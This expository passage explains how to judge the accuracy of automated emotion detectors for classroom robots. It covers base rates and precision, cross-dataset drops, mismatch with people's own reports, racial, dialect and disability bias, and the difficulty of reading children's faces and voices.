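A detector's hit rate, which engineers also call "recall" or "sensitivity", corresponds to the reliability of a cue. Its false-alarm rate is 1 minus its specificity. Precision is the chance that the robot is right when it names an emotion, so it matters most to a child who has just heard "You look sad".

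### One thousand checks

As an invented example, suppose a robot checks children's faces 1,000 times and the child is sad in 5% of the checks (the base rate). Its detector has a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%.

| | Child is sad | Child is not sad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot flags "sad" | 35 | 95 | 130 |
| Robot does not flag | 15 | 855 | 870 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 35 of the 130 flags are right, so precision is 27%. A child who hears "You look sad" is not sad nearly three times out of four. Accuracy is (35 + 855) / 1,000, or 89%, which is lower than that of the program that never flags anyone.

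A better hit rate would hardly help. If the robot caught all 50 sad cases, 50 of its 145 flags would be right, or 34%. The trouble comes from the false alarms, because there are 19 times as many checks on children who aren't sad. With a false-alarm rate of 2% and the original hit rate of 70%, the robot flags 35 true cases and 19 false ones, and precision rises to 65%. In general, for a base rate *b*, a hit rate *h* and a false-alarm rate *f*,

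precision = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)

The formula also shows why a detector can do well in a laboratory and badly in a school. Many test collections contain a much higher proportion of sad faces than a classroom does. If half the test cases are sad, the detector with the 10% false-alarm rate has a precision of 88%. In the classroom, its precision falls to 27%, even though its error rates are the same.

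Most detectors compute a score for sadness, and the robot speaks only if the score passes a threshold. Builders can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the detector will then miss more sad cases. Suppose 50 of 1,000 cases are sad, and a higher threshold cuts the false-alarm rate from 10% to 2% and the hit rate from 70% to 40%. The robot would then flag 20 sad cases and 19 others, so about half its flags would be right. To compare detectors independently of their thresholds, researchers use the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the emotion gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

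Mistakes also add up over a day. If the robot checks a contented child 20 times, with a false-alarm rate of 10% and independent errors, the chance of at least one wrong "You look sad" is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. At a rate of 2% it is still 33%. Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If a child's mouth turns down at rest, the robot may flag her as sad at almost every check and never flag the child next to her, and the average rate would not show this.

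### From posed faces to film stills

Küntzler, Höfling and Alpers (2021), in *Automatic Facial Expression Recognition in Standardized and Non-standardized Emotional Expressions*, tested three commercial systems on two kinds of picture. The systems were Microsoft's Azure Face API, Face++ from the Chinese company Megvii, and FaceReader from the Dutch company Noldus. The versions tested are several years old, so the scores are out of date, but few tests show so clearly how the type of picture affects the scores.

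The first set held 1,246 laboratory photographs of people posing six emotions or a neutral face, with 178 pictures of each. The second held 1,387 stills from films such as *Harry Potter*. Its makers searched the films' closed captions for words that suggested emotion, and trained coders then classified the faces. Nobody asked the actors in either set what they felt, so each label was the emotion that the person was meant to show or that coders saw.

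On the posed laboratory photographs, FaceReader was right 97% of the time, Azure 81% and Face++ 79%. On the film stills, Azure dropped to 57%, Face++ to 32% and FaceReader to 31%.

These percentages also leave out the pictures for which a system gave no usable result. FaceReader gave none for 74% of the stills, partly because Küntzler and colleagues discarded its low-quality readings, as users of the program are advised to do. It therefore named the right emotion in only about 8% of all the stills. Giving no result is not always a fault, but a buyer who sees only an accuracy figure cannot tell how often it happens.

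The averages hide the results for sadness. On the stills, Azure had a hit rate of 48% for sadness and a precision of 77%, while FaceReader had 16% and 32%. Azure's precision would be lower where sadness is rarer than in this test, in which about one processed still in six was sad. The published numbers imply a false-alarm rate of about 3% for Azure, so at a base rate of 5%, the formula above puts its precision slightly below one half. This estimate generously assumes that Azure would handle children in a classroom as well as it handled film actors.

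Küntzler and colleagues also had 101 people judge random samples of the same pictures. Overall, people did worse than FaceReader on the posed faces and about as well as Azure on the film stills. On the stills, they beat all three systems at recognizing anger and fear. Like the software, people did worse on the stills than on the posed faces, and they called many emotional faces neutral. They also called the disgusted faces in the stills angry more often than disgusted.

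*A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers* (Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues, 2020) went beyond film acting by including spontaneous expressions. It used 937 short videos. In 467 of them, volunteers portrayed an emotion on instruction. In the other 470, students watched film and television scenes chosen to provoke emotions. Fourteen people matched the labels 72% of the time, while the eight classifiers ranged from 48% to 62%. The two best classifiers came close to the human observers on the posed videos, but most of the eight did worse on the spontaneous ones.

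Dupré and colleagues suspect that developers trained the programs mostly on posed, exaggerated faces. They cite an earlier test by Yitzhak and colleagues, in which the program CERT recognised 89% of intense, stereotypical expressions but only 21% of subtle ones. People recognised 88% of the intense expressions and 79% of the subtle ones. A seven-year-old at her desk is more likely to make subtle expressions than intense ones.

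The spontaneous videos had two weaknesses as a test. The people who assembled the collection chose the labels by their own judgement, so on these clips the human score measures only how often observers agreed with other observers. The emotions were also unevenly spread, with 196 clips of happiness, 38 of sadness, 13 of fear and three of anger. A program that always answered "happy" would have been right on 42% of the clips, and three clips are too few to learn much about anger.

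### The same model on other people's photographs

Developers have since moved to large collections of photographs from the web, which contain more ordinary faces and worse lighting. Jamróz, Wysocka and Garbat (2026), in *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems*, checked whether a detector trained on one such collection works on another. They took three leading models and trained each separately on three collections, AffectNet, RAF-DB and ExpW. They then tested every version on all three. The labels came from observers and covered the six emotions on Ekman's list plus neutral. The accuracy of the best model, POSTER++, was as follows:

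| Trained on | Tested on AffectNet | Tested on RAF-DB | Tested on ExpW |
|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet | 67% | 75% | 54% |
| RAF-DB | 49% | 92% | 52% |
| ExpW | 42% | 77% | 73% |

An advertisement would cite the 92%, but the same model, with the same training, was right about half the time on the other two collections. The accuracy of another model, DAN, fell from 76% on RAF-DB to 37% on ExpW.

For each collection, the model trained on it scored best. Jamróz and colleagues conclude that a model always does best on the collection it learned from, but the models trained on AffectNet and ExpW both scored higher on RAF-DB than on their own test pictures. RAF-DB therefore seems to be an easy collection, and part of the 92% comes from the choice of test. AffectNet is harder, perhaps because its annotators disagreed so often, which leaves less for a detector to learn.

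They trace the drops mainly to the labels. Each team of annotators had its own habits, so the average "sad" face differs from one collection to the next. ExpW contains many faces labelled neutral, and models trained on it labelled too many faces neutral in other collections. Models trained on RAF-DB often confused surprise with fear when tested on AffectNet. Collecting more pictures labelled by the same annotators would not fix this, because the detector would only learn their habits more thoroughly.

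The study also shows how accuracy can hide failure on the less common emotions. In all three collections, happy faces were the most numerous and neutral ones came second. To check for this, Jamróz and colleagues computed an F1 score for each emotion:

F1 = 2 × precision × hit rate / (precision + hit rate)

F1 is high only if precision and hit rate are both high. The robot with 89% accuracy and a 10% false-alarm rate has an F1 score of just 0.39 for sadness. Averaging F1 over the emotions gives fear as much weight as happiness, even if the collection contains few frightened faces. On ExpW, POSTER++ had an accuracy of 73% but an average F1 of 0.50. The models did worst on fear, sadness and disgust, and a robot built to notice unhappy children needs to recognize at least two of those.

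### Tests against people's own reports

In all the tests so far, someone other than the person pictured decided the right answer. Two 2025 studies asked the people themselves, and the detector failed in both, although the software seemed to work.

van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, put 32 people in a moving simulator that imitated a self-driving car. The car went around a corner and braked for a stop sign, either gently or abruptly, and on some rides a pedestrian crossed the road. Throughout, the passengers turned a knob between 0, for extremely uncomfortable, and 10, for extremely comfortable. A webcam filmed their faces and electrodes measured the sweat on their fingers.

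The knob worked as the researchers had hoped. Comfort dropped as the car cornered and braked, and dropped most when the car drove abruptly while a pedestrian was crossing. The researchers then ran a facial emotion model on videos of that worst ride, using the 24 passengers whose data were good enough. The model labelled 15 of them "neutral" throughout. Of the other nine, it labelled eight mainly "happy", typically after the pedestrian had crossed, and it detected some surprise in four. Fear was never the top label. A car maker relying on this software would have concluded that most passengers felt nothing and most of the rest enjoyed the ride.

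The researchers watched the videos and found that the model had described the visible expressions correctly and missed no obvious reaction. A more accurate face reader would also have failed, because the passengers' faces did not show their discomfort, and the smiles may have been relief. The feeling was present but the expected cue was missing, the reverse of the concentrating child's case.

The study has limitations. The passengers knew that nobody could get hurt, so many may have been uncomfortable without being afraid, and "fear" may have been the wrong emotion to look for. The camera sat above eye level, and some passengers wore large eye-tracking glasses. But van Elburg and colleagues cite an earlier simulator experiment with a similar result. In that experiment, software classified 31,180 images of passengers in critical situations. It labelled 94.3% of them neutral and 4.4% happy,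 and none as fear.

Skin conductance did better. A model using only sweat readings made predictions that rose and fell with the knob ratings of all 14 people it was tested on, though the link was not statistically significant for three of them. A model using only the car's movements did better still, and adding the sweat readings barely improved it. The car's movements had an advantage because everyone had taken the same rides, but they were still more useful than the passengers' faces.

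*Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (Janssens, De Bock and colleagues, 2025) studied a setting closer to a classroom. Forty people each had six conversations with Furhat, a robot with a humanlike head, which explained recipes and asked questions. The script contained deliberate mistakes, such as interrupting, leaving out information or making irrelevant remarks. After replying to each thing the robot said, participants pressed a button to report whether they had noticed a mistake. They labelled 2,600 short exchanges this way and reported a mistake in 27% of them.

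The researchers trained models to predict the button presses from silent video of the person's face and upper body. The software picked the three moments with the most facial movement, and a neural network classified them. None of the versions beat guessing, and the best had an AUC of 0.48. To check the method, the researchers trained the same kind of network on 139 short clips from an online collection in which people were either plainly confused or neutral. There it reached an AUC of 0.78, so it could recognise confusion when the confusion was obvious. (Its accuracy of 69.7% on those clips would have been no evidence of anything, because about 70% of them showed confusion.)

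Seventeen people then watched 20 of the robot conversations without sound and did no better. They were right 56% of the time on average, while always answering "no mistake" would have been right 70% of the time. They spotted half of the mistakes but also saw a mistake in 41% of the exchanges without one, so only about a third of the mistakes they reported were real. They agreed with one another no more than chance would predict.

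Janssens and colleagues conclude that people often notice a robot's mistake without visibly showing it. The button may have contributed, since someone who has just reported a mistake has less reason to frown about it, and the robot never reacted to frowns. The automatic method for choosing moments found only 30 of the 49 that the researchers had marked by hand, but this cannot explain the human raters' failure, because they saw the whole exchanges. The raters did not hear the words, and a detector with a microphone might do better, for example when a person answers "What?".

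### Language models against human raters

Multimodal language models do better than older systems at many tasks, and on some tests they now match people. In almost all of these tests, observers supply the labels.

The most favourable result comes from *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, 2026), which used 2,500 computer-generated portraits. Four psychology experts had rated the portraits for 40 emotions, each on a scale from 0 (absent) to 7. The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and it counts large disagreements more than small ones. Agreement between pairs of experts averaged only 0.20 across the 40 emotions and 0.47 across the five where they agreed most (elation, amusement, anger, surprise and gratitude).

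Hallmen and colleagues tested eleven freely available models. When the models wrote out a list of ratings, their average agreement with an individual expert on those five emotions was 0.43, slightly below the agreement between two experts. The researchers then asked a separate question about each emotion, such as "Does this face express anger?", and used the probability the model assigned to the word "yes". This raised the average to 0.55, and all eleven models agreed with an expert more closely than another expert did. Only one was clearly better than the average of three experts.

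How a model is prompted can affect its score more than which model is used. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about zero when the prompt demanded exactly 25 emotions for every face, because it had to add many that nobody saw. With another prompt, it scored 0.43. So a claim that a model is no better than guessing can be as misleading as a claim that it is excellent.

To get the higher scores, a robot builder would need to convert the probabilities to the experts' scale, as the researchers did using ratings of other portraits from the same set. Without this step, only two of the eleven models were clearly better than a second expert. On real photographs of people posing six expressions, the yes-or-no questions improved accuracy by only three percentage points on average. The portraits were generated, so they showed no real person whose feelings could settle a disagreement between the experts.

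The models do less well on moving faces. For *Chehre*, people acted out 40 emojis, and software transferred their movements to synthetic faces. Models then chose a description for each video from a short list that always included "none". The right answer was the description that viewers had rated highest on average, so it was again an observer label. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it 43.5% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra 42.7%. GPT-5.6-Terra scored 33% on the 300 videos that viewers disagreed about most, against 59% on the 300 they agreed about most. Part of the shortfall therefore comes from the videos, and a single human viewer would presumably also miss the group's top-rated description quite often.

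GPT-5.6-Terra also answered "none" for 18% of the videos although most viewers saw an expression in them, compared with 3% for Gemini. This could be the better error for a robot to make, since saying nothing to a sad child may do less harm than naming the wrong emotion.

Results for voices are similar. In *VocalAffectBench* (2026), the best of six systems, Gemini 3.5 Flash, named the right emotion in 124 of 280 audio clips, or 44.3%, and the six averaged 35.1%. The systems answered "neutral" far too often. They found 76% of the neutral clips, but only 24% of their "neutral" answers were right. They found only 15% of the fearful clips, but 78% of their "fearful" answers were right. If fear were as common in the classroom as in the test, a robot using such a system would seldom wrongly tell a child that she sounded scared, but it would miss most of the children who did. An answer counted as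 right if it matched the emotion assigned to the clip, so a buyer would need to know who assigned the emotions before treating 44.3% as a score for recognising feelings.

Detectors are compared with people's own reports less often, and they score lower. El-Tawil and colleagues gave the words of their unscripted monologues to a language model, gpt-oss-20B, without extra training. Its estimates agreed with the speakers' own ratings at 0.34 for how pleasant they felt and 0.04 for how aroused they felt, where 1 is perfect. Newer models may well match observers better, but whether they can match self-reports more closely depends partly on how much people show or say, which a better model cannot change.

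### Reading an accuracy claim

If a company offered a school a robot that "recognises children's emotions with 92% accuracy", four questions would help the school judge that number.

- Which label? The right answers may come from instructions to actors, from onlookers or from the people themselves. A match with onlookers supports "You look sad" at best. It is also worth asking how often two onlookers agreed with each other, because 92% agreement with labels that people dispute suggests that the detector has learned one team's habits.

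- Which faces? A score on posed faces, or on pictures from the same collection as the training pictures, will probably be too high for a classroom. The school should ask for results from a collection that played no part in the training, with similar ages, lighting and camera angles. It should also ask how many faces the company left out because the software could not read them.

- Which base rate? The company should state how common each emotion was in its test. Precision from a test where half the faces were sad is of no use to a school where few are. The hit rate and false-alarm rate are more useful, because the school can put them into the formula for precision together with its own estimate of how often children are sad.

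- Which errors? The school needs separate figures for each emotion, and the score of a program that always gives the commonest answer. It also needs the number of cases. If the company tested only 50 sad children and the robot caught 35, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 83%. How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens next. A teacher who receives a silent alert can look at the child and dismiss it, but a robot that has already told a contented child "You look sad" cannot take it back.

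## Checking for differences by race, sex, culture and disability

A detector can do well on average but work badly for some children. To check for this, a tester calculates the hit rate, false-alarm rate and calibration separately for each group and compares them.

### One detector, two groups

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classroom robot makes 2,000 checks on each of two groups of children. In both groups the child is sad in 5% of the checks, and the robot flags 70% of those checks. But it wrongly flags 5% of the other checks in group A and 15% in group B.

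| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sad cases | 100 | 100 |
| Sad cases flagged | 70 | 70 |
| Other cases | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| Other cases flagged | 95 | 285 |
| Flags that are right | 70 of 165 (42%) | 70 of 355 (20%) |

If the robot checks a contented child 20 times a day, it will wrongly say "You look sad" once a day on average in group A and three times in group B. Together, the groups have a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the same as the detector in the earlier example of 1,000 checks. A buyer who saw only these overall figures, or compared only the groups' hit rates, would miss the difference.

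Calibration can mislead in the same way. Suppose the detector gives 100 answers at 70% confidence for each group, and 85 are right for group A but only 55 for group B. Over all 200 answers, 70% are right, so the detector looks perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence is 15 points too low for group A and 15 points too high for group B.

These comparisons can also conflict. Suppose sadness were present in 5% of checks in group A and 10% in group B. A detector with a 70% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate in both groups would be right in 27% of its flags for group A and 44% for group B. Unless a detector makes no false alarms, it cannot have equal hit rates, equal false-alarm rates and equal precision in groups with different base rates. For a robot that speaks its label aloud, the false-alarm rate probably matters most.

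Differences between groups are harder to check when the groups are small or when a collection has several pictures of each person. Hallmen, Kampa and André (2026), in *Whose Face Is It Anyway?*, ran five face models on one such collection of children's photographs. The models were right about 53% of the pictures of South Asian children, 61% of those of White children and 60% of those of Black children. There were only 10 South Asian children, so two or three unusual faces could have produced the gap. The researchers therefore tested it by resampling children instead of single pictures, and found that chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 50 if there were no real difference. They still call the result exploratory.

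### Smiling faces labelled angry

The best-known early comparison, Rhue's *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), ran 400 portraits of professional basketball players through earlier versions of Face++ and Microsoft's Face API, two systems that Küntzler and colleagues later tested. The players were similar in age and build, dressed alike and looking at the camera, which removed many other explanations for a difference in scores. On average, Face++ scored Black players as twice as angry as White players, and Microsoft's system scored them as three times as contemptuous.

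In an article for The Conversation, *Emotion reading tech fails the racial bias test*, Rhue gave the example of Darren Collison, who is Black, and Gordon Hayward, who is White. Both are smiling in their portraits, and Face++ scored their smiles 48.7 and 48.1 out of 100, but it rated Collison 27% angry and Hayward 0.13% angry.

Face++ scored Black players as angrier than white players at every degree of smiling. Microsoft's system scored Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, but the gap disappeared as the smiles widened. Developers could reduce the gap in Microsoft's system by having it give no answer for ambiguous faces, but that would do little about the gap in Face++.

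Rhue's study shows that the software gave different answers for similar smiles. It cannot give hit rates or false-alarm rates because her pictures had no labels to check the answers against. The versions she tested are no longer current.

Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, found a similar pattern in two later models, one trained on AffectNet and the other on RAF-DB. They ran the models on FairFace, a collection of 108,000 photographs in which observers have recorded each person's apparent race. From the results they drew 2,650 faces and looked at those that the models had labelled angry, sad, contemptuous or disgusted. Many of these people were smiling or had no expression at all:

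| Apparent race | Smiling | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4% | 32.7% |
| Latino | 29.8% | 42.7% |
| Black | 33.0% | 51.2% |
| Indian | 35.2% | 53.9% |
| East Asian | 35.6% | 47.8% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7% | 41.6% |

Together, smiling and neutral faces received 84% of the negative labels on Black faces, compared with 56% on White faces. For smiling faces, the difference between White and Latino people could be due to chance.

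These percentages are shares of the models' negative labels, so they depend on how often each group smiles as well as on the models' errors. If the Black people in FairFace smiled more often than the White people, a larger share of their negative labels would fall on smiles even if the models misread every group's smiles equally often. False-alarm rates for each group would show whether the models misread some groups' smiles more often.

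In *Faces of Fairness*, Hosseini, Fard and Mahoor (2025) trained seven models on four merged collections of web photographs and compared their hit rates across groups. For sadness, the gap between racial groups ranged from 11 to 25 points depending on the model, while the gap between men and women was at most about 7.

Accuracy was a poor guide to these gaps. POSTER, a forerunner of the model that did best in the tests by Jamróz and colleagues, was the most accurate model, but its racial gap averaged over all emotions was among the largest. Its gap for sadness was the second smallest, at 12 points, while its gap for fear was 25 points. A builder therefore needs the figures for the particular emotion that the robot will name.

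### Words, voices and language models

Some of the widest gaps in false alarms are in programs that detect emotions in text. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), Dorn, Chance and colleagues tested such programs on 875 tweets from Los Angeles. About half were rich in features of African American Vernacular English, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary, and only African American speakers of the dialect labeled that half. SpanEmo, a popular program, wrongly found anger in 25% of the other tweets and 60% of the dialect tweets. GPT-4o-mini made far fewer false alarms, but its false-alarm rate for anger was still 2.8 times as high on the dialect tweets. It also missed joy in them four times as often.

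A talking robot has to turn speech into words before it can look for emotion in them, and this step adds errors. According to *CO-VADA* (2025), speech recognisers make more mistakes with Scottish English, African American English and the speech of people with dysarthria, a condition in which weak or poorly coordinated muscles make speech unclear.

Checks on detectors that use the sound of the voice have mainly compared female and male speakers. *Explainable Speech Emotion Recognition* (Ogunnubi, Li and Schuller, 2026) reports signs of gender bias in two widely used speech models, HuBERT and WavLM. *ERM-MinMaxGAP* (2026) describes a test that a builder could copy, which measures the differences in hit rate and false-alarm rate between female and male speakers for each emotion and then averages them. The figures for each emotion are worth reading before the average, because a 20-point gap for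 sadness and none for six other emotions averages out at about 3 points. *Is It Still Fair?* (2025) checks whether a model that treats men and women equally in one language still does so in another.

In *Seeing Race, Feeling Bias* (2025), Kamruzzaman, Cercas Curry and colleagues asked four multimodal language models which emotion a person would mainly feel in 2,100 situations, such as learning that a friend was spreading rumours. When the question named the person's race, the models answered "anger" 34,300 times for Black people and 24,600 times for Asian people in the same situations. When the question instead came with a photograph of a neutral face, the difference was smaller but still present.

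The faces in that experiment showed no emotion, so it tested what the models predict people would feel. Such predictions could still affect a robot that combines an image of a child's face with information about her morning.

In *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models in Identifying Human Facial Emotions*, by contrast, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the emotions on 672 posed faces with no significant difference in accuracy by the actor's sex or race. But posed faces are usually clear, and the gap in Microsoft's system appeared when expressions were ambiguous, so a test on posed faces could miss it. In *FAIR_XAI* (2026), which tested models on assessing people's wellbeing, Phi-3.5-Vision's accuracy differed by 15 points between white and non-white participants.

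Culture affects how well machines infer emotions from context as well as from faces. *Tears or Cheers?* (2026) tested language models in seven languages and found that they had not adequately learned how people outside the West tend to respond emotionally. *ArtECulture* (2026) found that models' accuracy varied widely when they predicted the emotions that artworks evoke in Chinese, Arabic and English-speaking cultures. The language of the prompts explains only part of this variation.

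### Where the differences come from

One source of differences between groups is the choice of people in the training data. Only about 30 of the 761 pictures (4%) that Khan and Stinson drew from AffectNet and RAF-DB showed people with the darkest skin tones, too few to check whether annotators had labelled these pictures more negatively than others.

They also judged 46.5% of the AffectNet sample and 35.3% of the RAF-DB sample to be posed, although both collections are supposed to show faces from everyday life. Their signs of posing included film actors, plain studio backgrounds and smiles without raised cheeks. The smiles are a doubtful sign, since the judo winners showed that raised cheeks are only loosely tied to happiness. Still, a large share of acted pictures matters for bias because film roles can carry stereotypes about how women or Black people show emotion.

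A second source is the observers. Khan and Stinson cite research in which people more often saw anger in Black children than in White children. In *Validation of the P1vital® Faces Set for Use as Stimuli*, people recognised anger better on men's faces and sadness better on women's, perhaps because male and female actors posed the emotions differently or because observers expected different emotions from them. Language models' labels for the tweets mostly matched outsiders' labels more closely than those of the dialect's speakers.

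A model can also exaggerate the judgements it has learned from people. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* reports that GPT-4o chose the face with the higher human competence rating 88% of the time, while people chose it about 63% of the time. The experiment concerned character, but a similar exaggeration in an emotion detector would make it more biased than its annotators.

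Rules about showing emotion are a third source. Dorn and colleagues give the example of "You're a fool", which White readers may take as an insult but which is often banter among African Americans. Such rules can also apply to facial expressions, which may be why the Japanese viewers in the webcam study showed fainter ones.

Disability can change the facial and vocal cues that detectors use. Parkinson's disease often reduces facial movement and makes the voice quieter and flatter, so a detector may label a cheerful grandfather neutral or sad. A person with paralysis on one side of the face smiles with one corner of the mouth, and someone with Moebius syndrome may be unable to smile at all. Autistic people's expressions can differ in timing and strength from what others expect, and non-autistic observers often misread them.

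The face audits described above did not compare disabled people with others, so a school with an autistic pupil cannot use them to estimate how often the robot would misread his emotions. Even the Spanish co-therapist robot would need to be tested against autistic children's own accounts of their feelings, where the children can give them.

### What the remedies change

Jamróz and colleagues recommend more balanced training data, which helps when a detector was trained on too few faces or voices of some kind. If no examples from a group are available, software can sometimes create substitutes. *CO-VADA*, for example, changes the speaker's voice in a recording while keeping the same emotional speech.

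A detector can be biased even if its training data has equal numbers of people from each group. If annotators have labelled 30% of the Black faces and 10% of the White faces angry, a detector trained on 10,000 of each still learns to connect Black faces with anger. Hosseini and colleagues cite studies in which models remained biased after researchers had balanced the data.

Another approach is to have the data relabelled by people who share a speaker's dialect or know a child well, since they may read the cues better. The person's own report is better still, where it is available. Relabelling is hard to do at scale. Dorn and colleagues had three annotators who spoke the dialect, and about a quarter of the dialect tweets got a label from only one of them. They call their labels "silver" because so few people cannot speak for a whole community. They also tested Latimer, a version of GPT further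 trained on community texts such as oral histories, but it reduced the ratio of false alarms for anger only from 2.8 to 2.6.

A builder can also set a separate threshold for each group. In the example at the start of this section, a stricter threshold for group B could cut its false-alarm rate from 15% to 5%. If this also lowered the hit rate to 45%, the robot would flag 45 sad cases and 95 others, so its flags would be right 32% of the time instead of 20%. The two groups would then have equal false-alarm rates, but the robot would miss 55% of the sad cases in group B, compared with 30% in group A.

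To use such thresholds, the robot has to determine which group a child belongs to. The models that Kamruzzaman and colleagues tested identified people's race correctly from photographs only 77% of the time when choosing among four options. Children of mixed heritage fit no single threshold, and few parents would want a classroom robot to sort pupils by race when judging how sad they look.

Personal calibration avoids that problem by comparing each child's face with her own resting face. The invented detector from the section on training scores sadness as AU4 + 2 × AU15. With her face at rest, a child whose mouth naturally turns down (AU15 = 0.5) scores 1 for sad and 0 for angry and happy, which softmax converts to 58% sad. If the software first subtracts her resting value, all three scores are 0 and each emotion gets 33%, so sadness no longer ranks highest.

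Comparing a person's expressions with a recording of their own face at rest helps with differences in resting faces, faint expressions and perhaps one-sided paralysis. It doesn't help when a person never makes the movement the software looks for. If the software records a child's resting face during an unhappy month, it will treat her unhappiness as normal.

Adjusting the detector to a whole school is a middle option. Hallmen, Kampa and André retrained only the last stage of their models on data from a few dozen children in the collection they were testing. Accuracy rose by 13 to 28 points on the two largest collections, but the gain did not carry over to other collections. A school would therefore need labelled recordings of its own pupils, and the improvement would still be measured by how well the detector agreed with the people who labelled them.

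A biased detector can look fair when it is tested against the judgments of observers who share its bias. Suppose observers wrongly see sadness in 5% of the contented children in group A and 15% of those in group B, and a detector learns to reproduce their answers exactly. It will make no false alarms in either group when checked against the observers' answers, but its false-alarm rates will be 5% in group A and 15% in group B when checked against what the children say they feel.

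### Equal errors and a weak cue

Even truly equal error rates do not make a detector useful. A program that flagged 10% of children at random would have a hit rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 10% in every group. It would pass a comparison by race, sex or disability, but if 5% of children had the emotion it was meant to detect, only 5% of its flags would be right. If lowered brows and a turned-down mouth are only weakly linked to sadness in children, a detector that relies on them has a milder form of the same weakness, even with equal error rates.

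*FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) found a real case of this, though with questions about jobs, crime and health instead of emotions. It tested eight vision-language models on 1,505 photographs of faces. Some of the questions could not be answered from a face, such as whether someone was a doctor or a nurse, so the right answer was "Cannot tell". Llama-3.2-Vision gave some other answer 99% of the time, but with a gap of only 0.7 points between demographic groups, the smallest of the eight. Ovis2.5 gave some other answer about 5% of the time, with a gap of 7 points, so a buyer who compared only the gaps would have picked Llama.

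## How well detectors work on children

Researchers trained most of the detectors described so far on pictures and recordings of adults and mostly tested them on adults too, so their scores are a poor guide to how well a classroom robot will detect a seven-year-old's emotions. A child's face and voice differ from an adult's, the child is still learning to control them, and developers have few recordings of children to train or test on.

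### Why adult results do not carry over

A young child has a large forehead, a small jaw and full cheeks. Software that learned where adults' brows and lip corners sit can mistake these proportions for movements. According to *Deep Adaptation of Adult-Child Facial Expressions by Fusing Landmark Features* (2022), the shape of the face and the way its muscles move develop gradually throughout childhood, so the same expression can look different at four, seven and thirty. Models tuned to children's expressions also do poorly on adults, so a robot that reads both pupils and teachers needs training examples of both.

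In the audit of children's photographs by Hallmen and colleagues, all five adult-trained models lost accuracy on faces with open mouths and, to a lesser degree, on children looking away from the camera, but not on closed mouths or direct gazes. This matters for robots because children often have their mouths open when talking to them. The researchers had no photographs of adults taken under the same conditions, so they could not show that age itself caused the drop. They also found that the models' ratings of valence and arousal became much less accurate on unfamiliar datasets, and that retraining could fix errors in naming emotions much more easily than errors in these ratings. A builder who replaces labels such as "sad" with valence and arousal ratings may therefore get less accurate results on children.

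Children's voices are also a problem. *ChildVox* (2026) cites several studies in which speech recognisers trained on adults did much worse on children, whose voices change as they grow and who pronounce words and converse differently. *Arabic Little STT* (2025) tested Whisper, a widely used recogniser, on 355 utterances recorded in classrooms by 288 Arabic-speaking children aged 6 to 13. The best version of Whisper had a word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken) of 66% on the children and under 20% on adults. Even one error can reverse a child's meaning. If she says "I'm not sad any more" and the software drops "not", the error rate is only 20%.

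Training data for children is scarce. *Subjective ratings and emotional recognition of children's facial expressions* (Prada, Garrido and colleagues, 2018) lists eleven collections of photographs that include children's faces, four of which show fewer than 20 children. The largest set devoted to children has 1,192 pictures, compared with about 319,000 in AffectNet. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) reports that most researchers test their audio software on private recordings, so others can't easily check the results.

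The best label for a feeling is the person's own report, which is also harder to get from a child. Infants cannot give one, and older children may lack the words. Abbasi, Spitale and colleagues (2024) point out in *Analysing Children’s Responses from Multiple Modalities During Robot-Assisted Assessment of Mental Wellbeing* that children may also give the answers they think adults expect. Researchers often ask a parent instead, but parents also have to infer the feeling from what they observe.

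### How well adults read children's faces

Before judging software, it helps to know how well people do. The Child Affective Facial Expression set (CAFE) contains the 1,192 photographs mentioned above, of 154 children aged two to eight. The photographer demonstrated an expression, the child copied it, and the makers kept the poses that they thought had succeeded. Untrained students in the United States then chose one of seven labels for each picture. Prada and colleagues later showed 283 of the pictures to 450 Portuguese adults. The percentages of right answers were as follows:

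| Expression | All 1,192 photographs | The 283 selected photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 85% | 89% |
| Surprise | 72% | 80% |
| Anger | 66% | 79% |
| Neutral | 66% | 75% |
| Disgust | 64% | 69% |
| Sadness | 62% | 70% |
| Fear | 42% | 58% |
| All | 66% | 76.8% |

People are more likely to quote the 76.8% figure, but it comes from an easier test. Prada and colleagues used only pictures that more than half of the students had already labelled correctly, and if a child had posed the same emotion twice, they used the version that the students had recognised better. The fairer figure is 66%, compared with 14% for guessing.

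In both tests, the right answer was the expression the photographer had asked for, so neither shows whether adults can tell what a child feels. The Portuguese viewers rated the sad faces as the least genuine, at 4.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 5.2 for the happy ones. Overall, parents were right 74% of the time and other people 79%, although parents with a child of eight or under did better than those with only older children.

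Experts disagree about children's faces as well. For *The Child Emotion Facial Expression Set* (ChildEFES; Negrão, Osorio and colleagues, 2021), researchers in São Paulo filmed 132 children aged four to six as they watched cartoons chosen to bring on particular emotions and as they posed expressions on request. One expert in the Facial Action Coding System picked out 3,668 photographs and clips and named the emotion in each. A second expert agreed on only 1,985, or 54%, and the researchers dropped the rest. Two more experts then looked at those 1,985 and agreed with each other on 73%.

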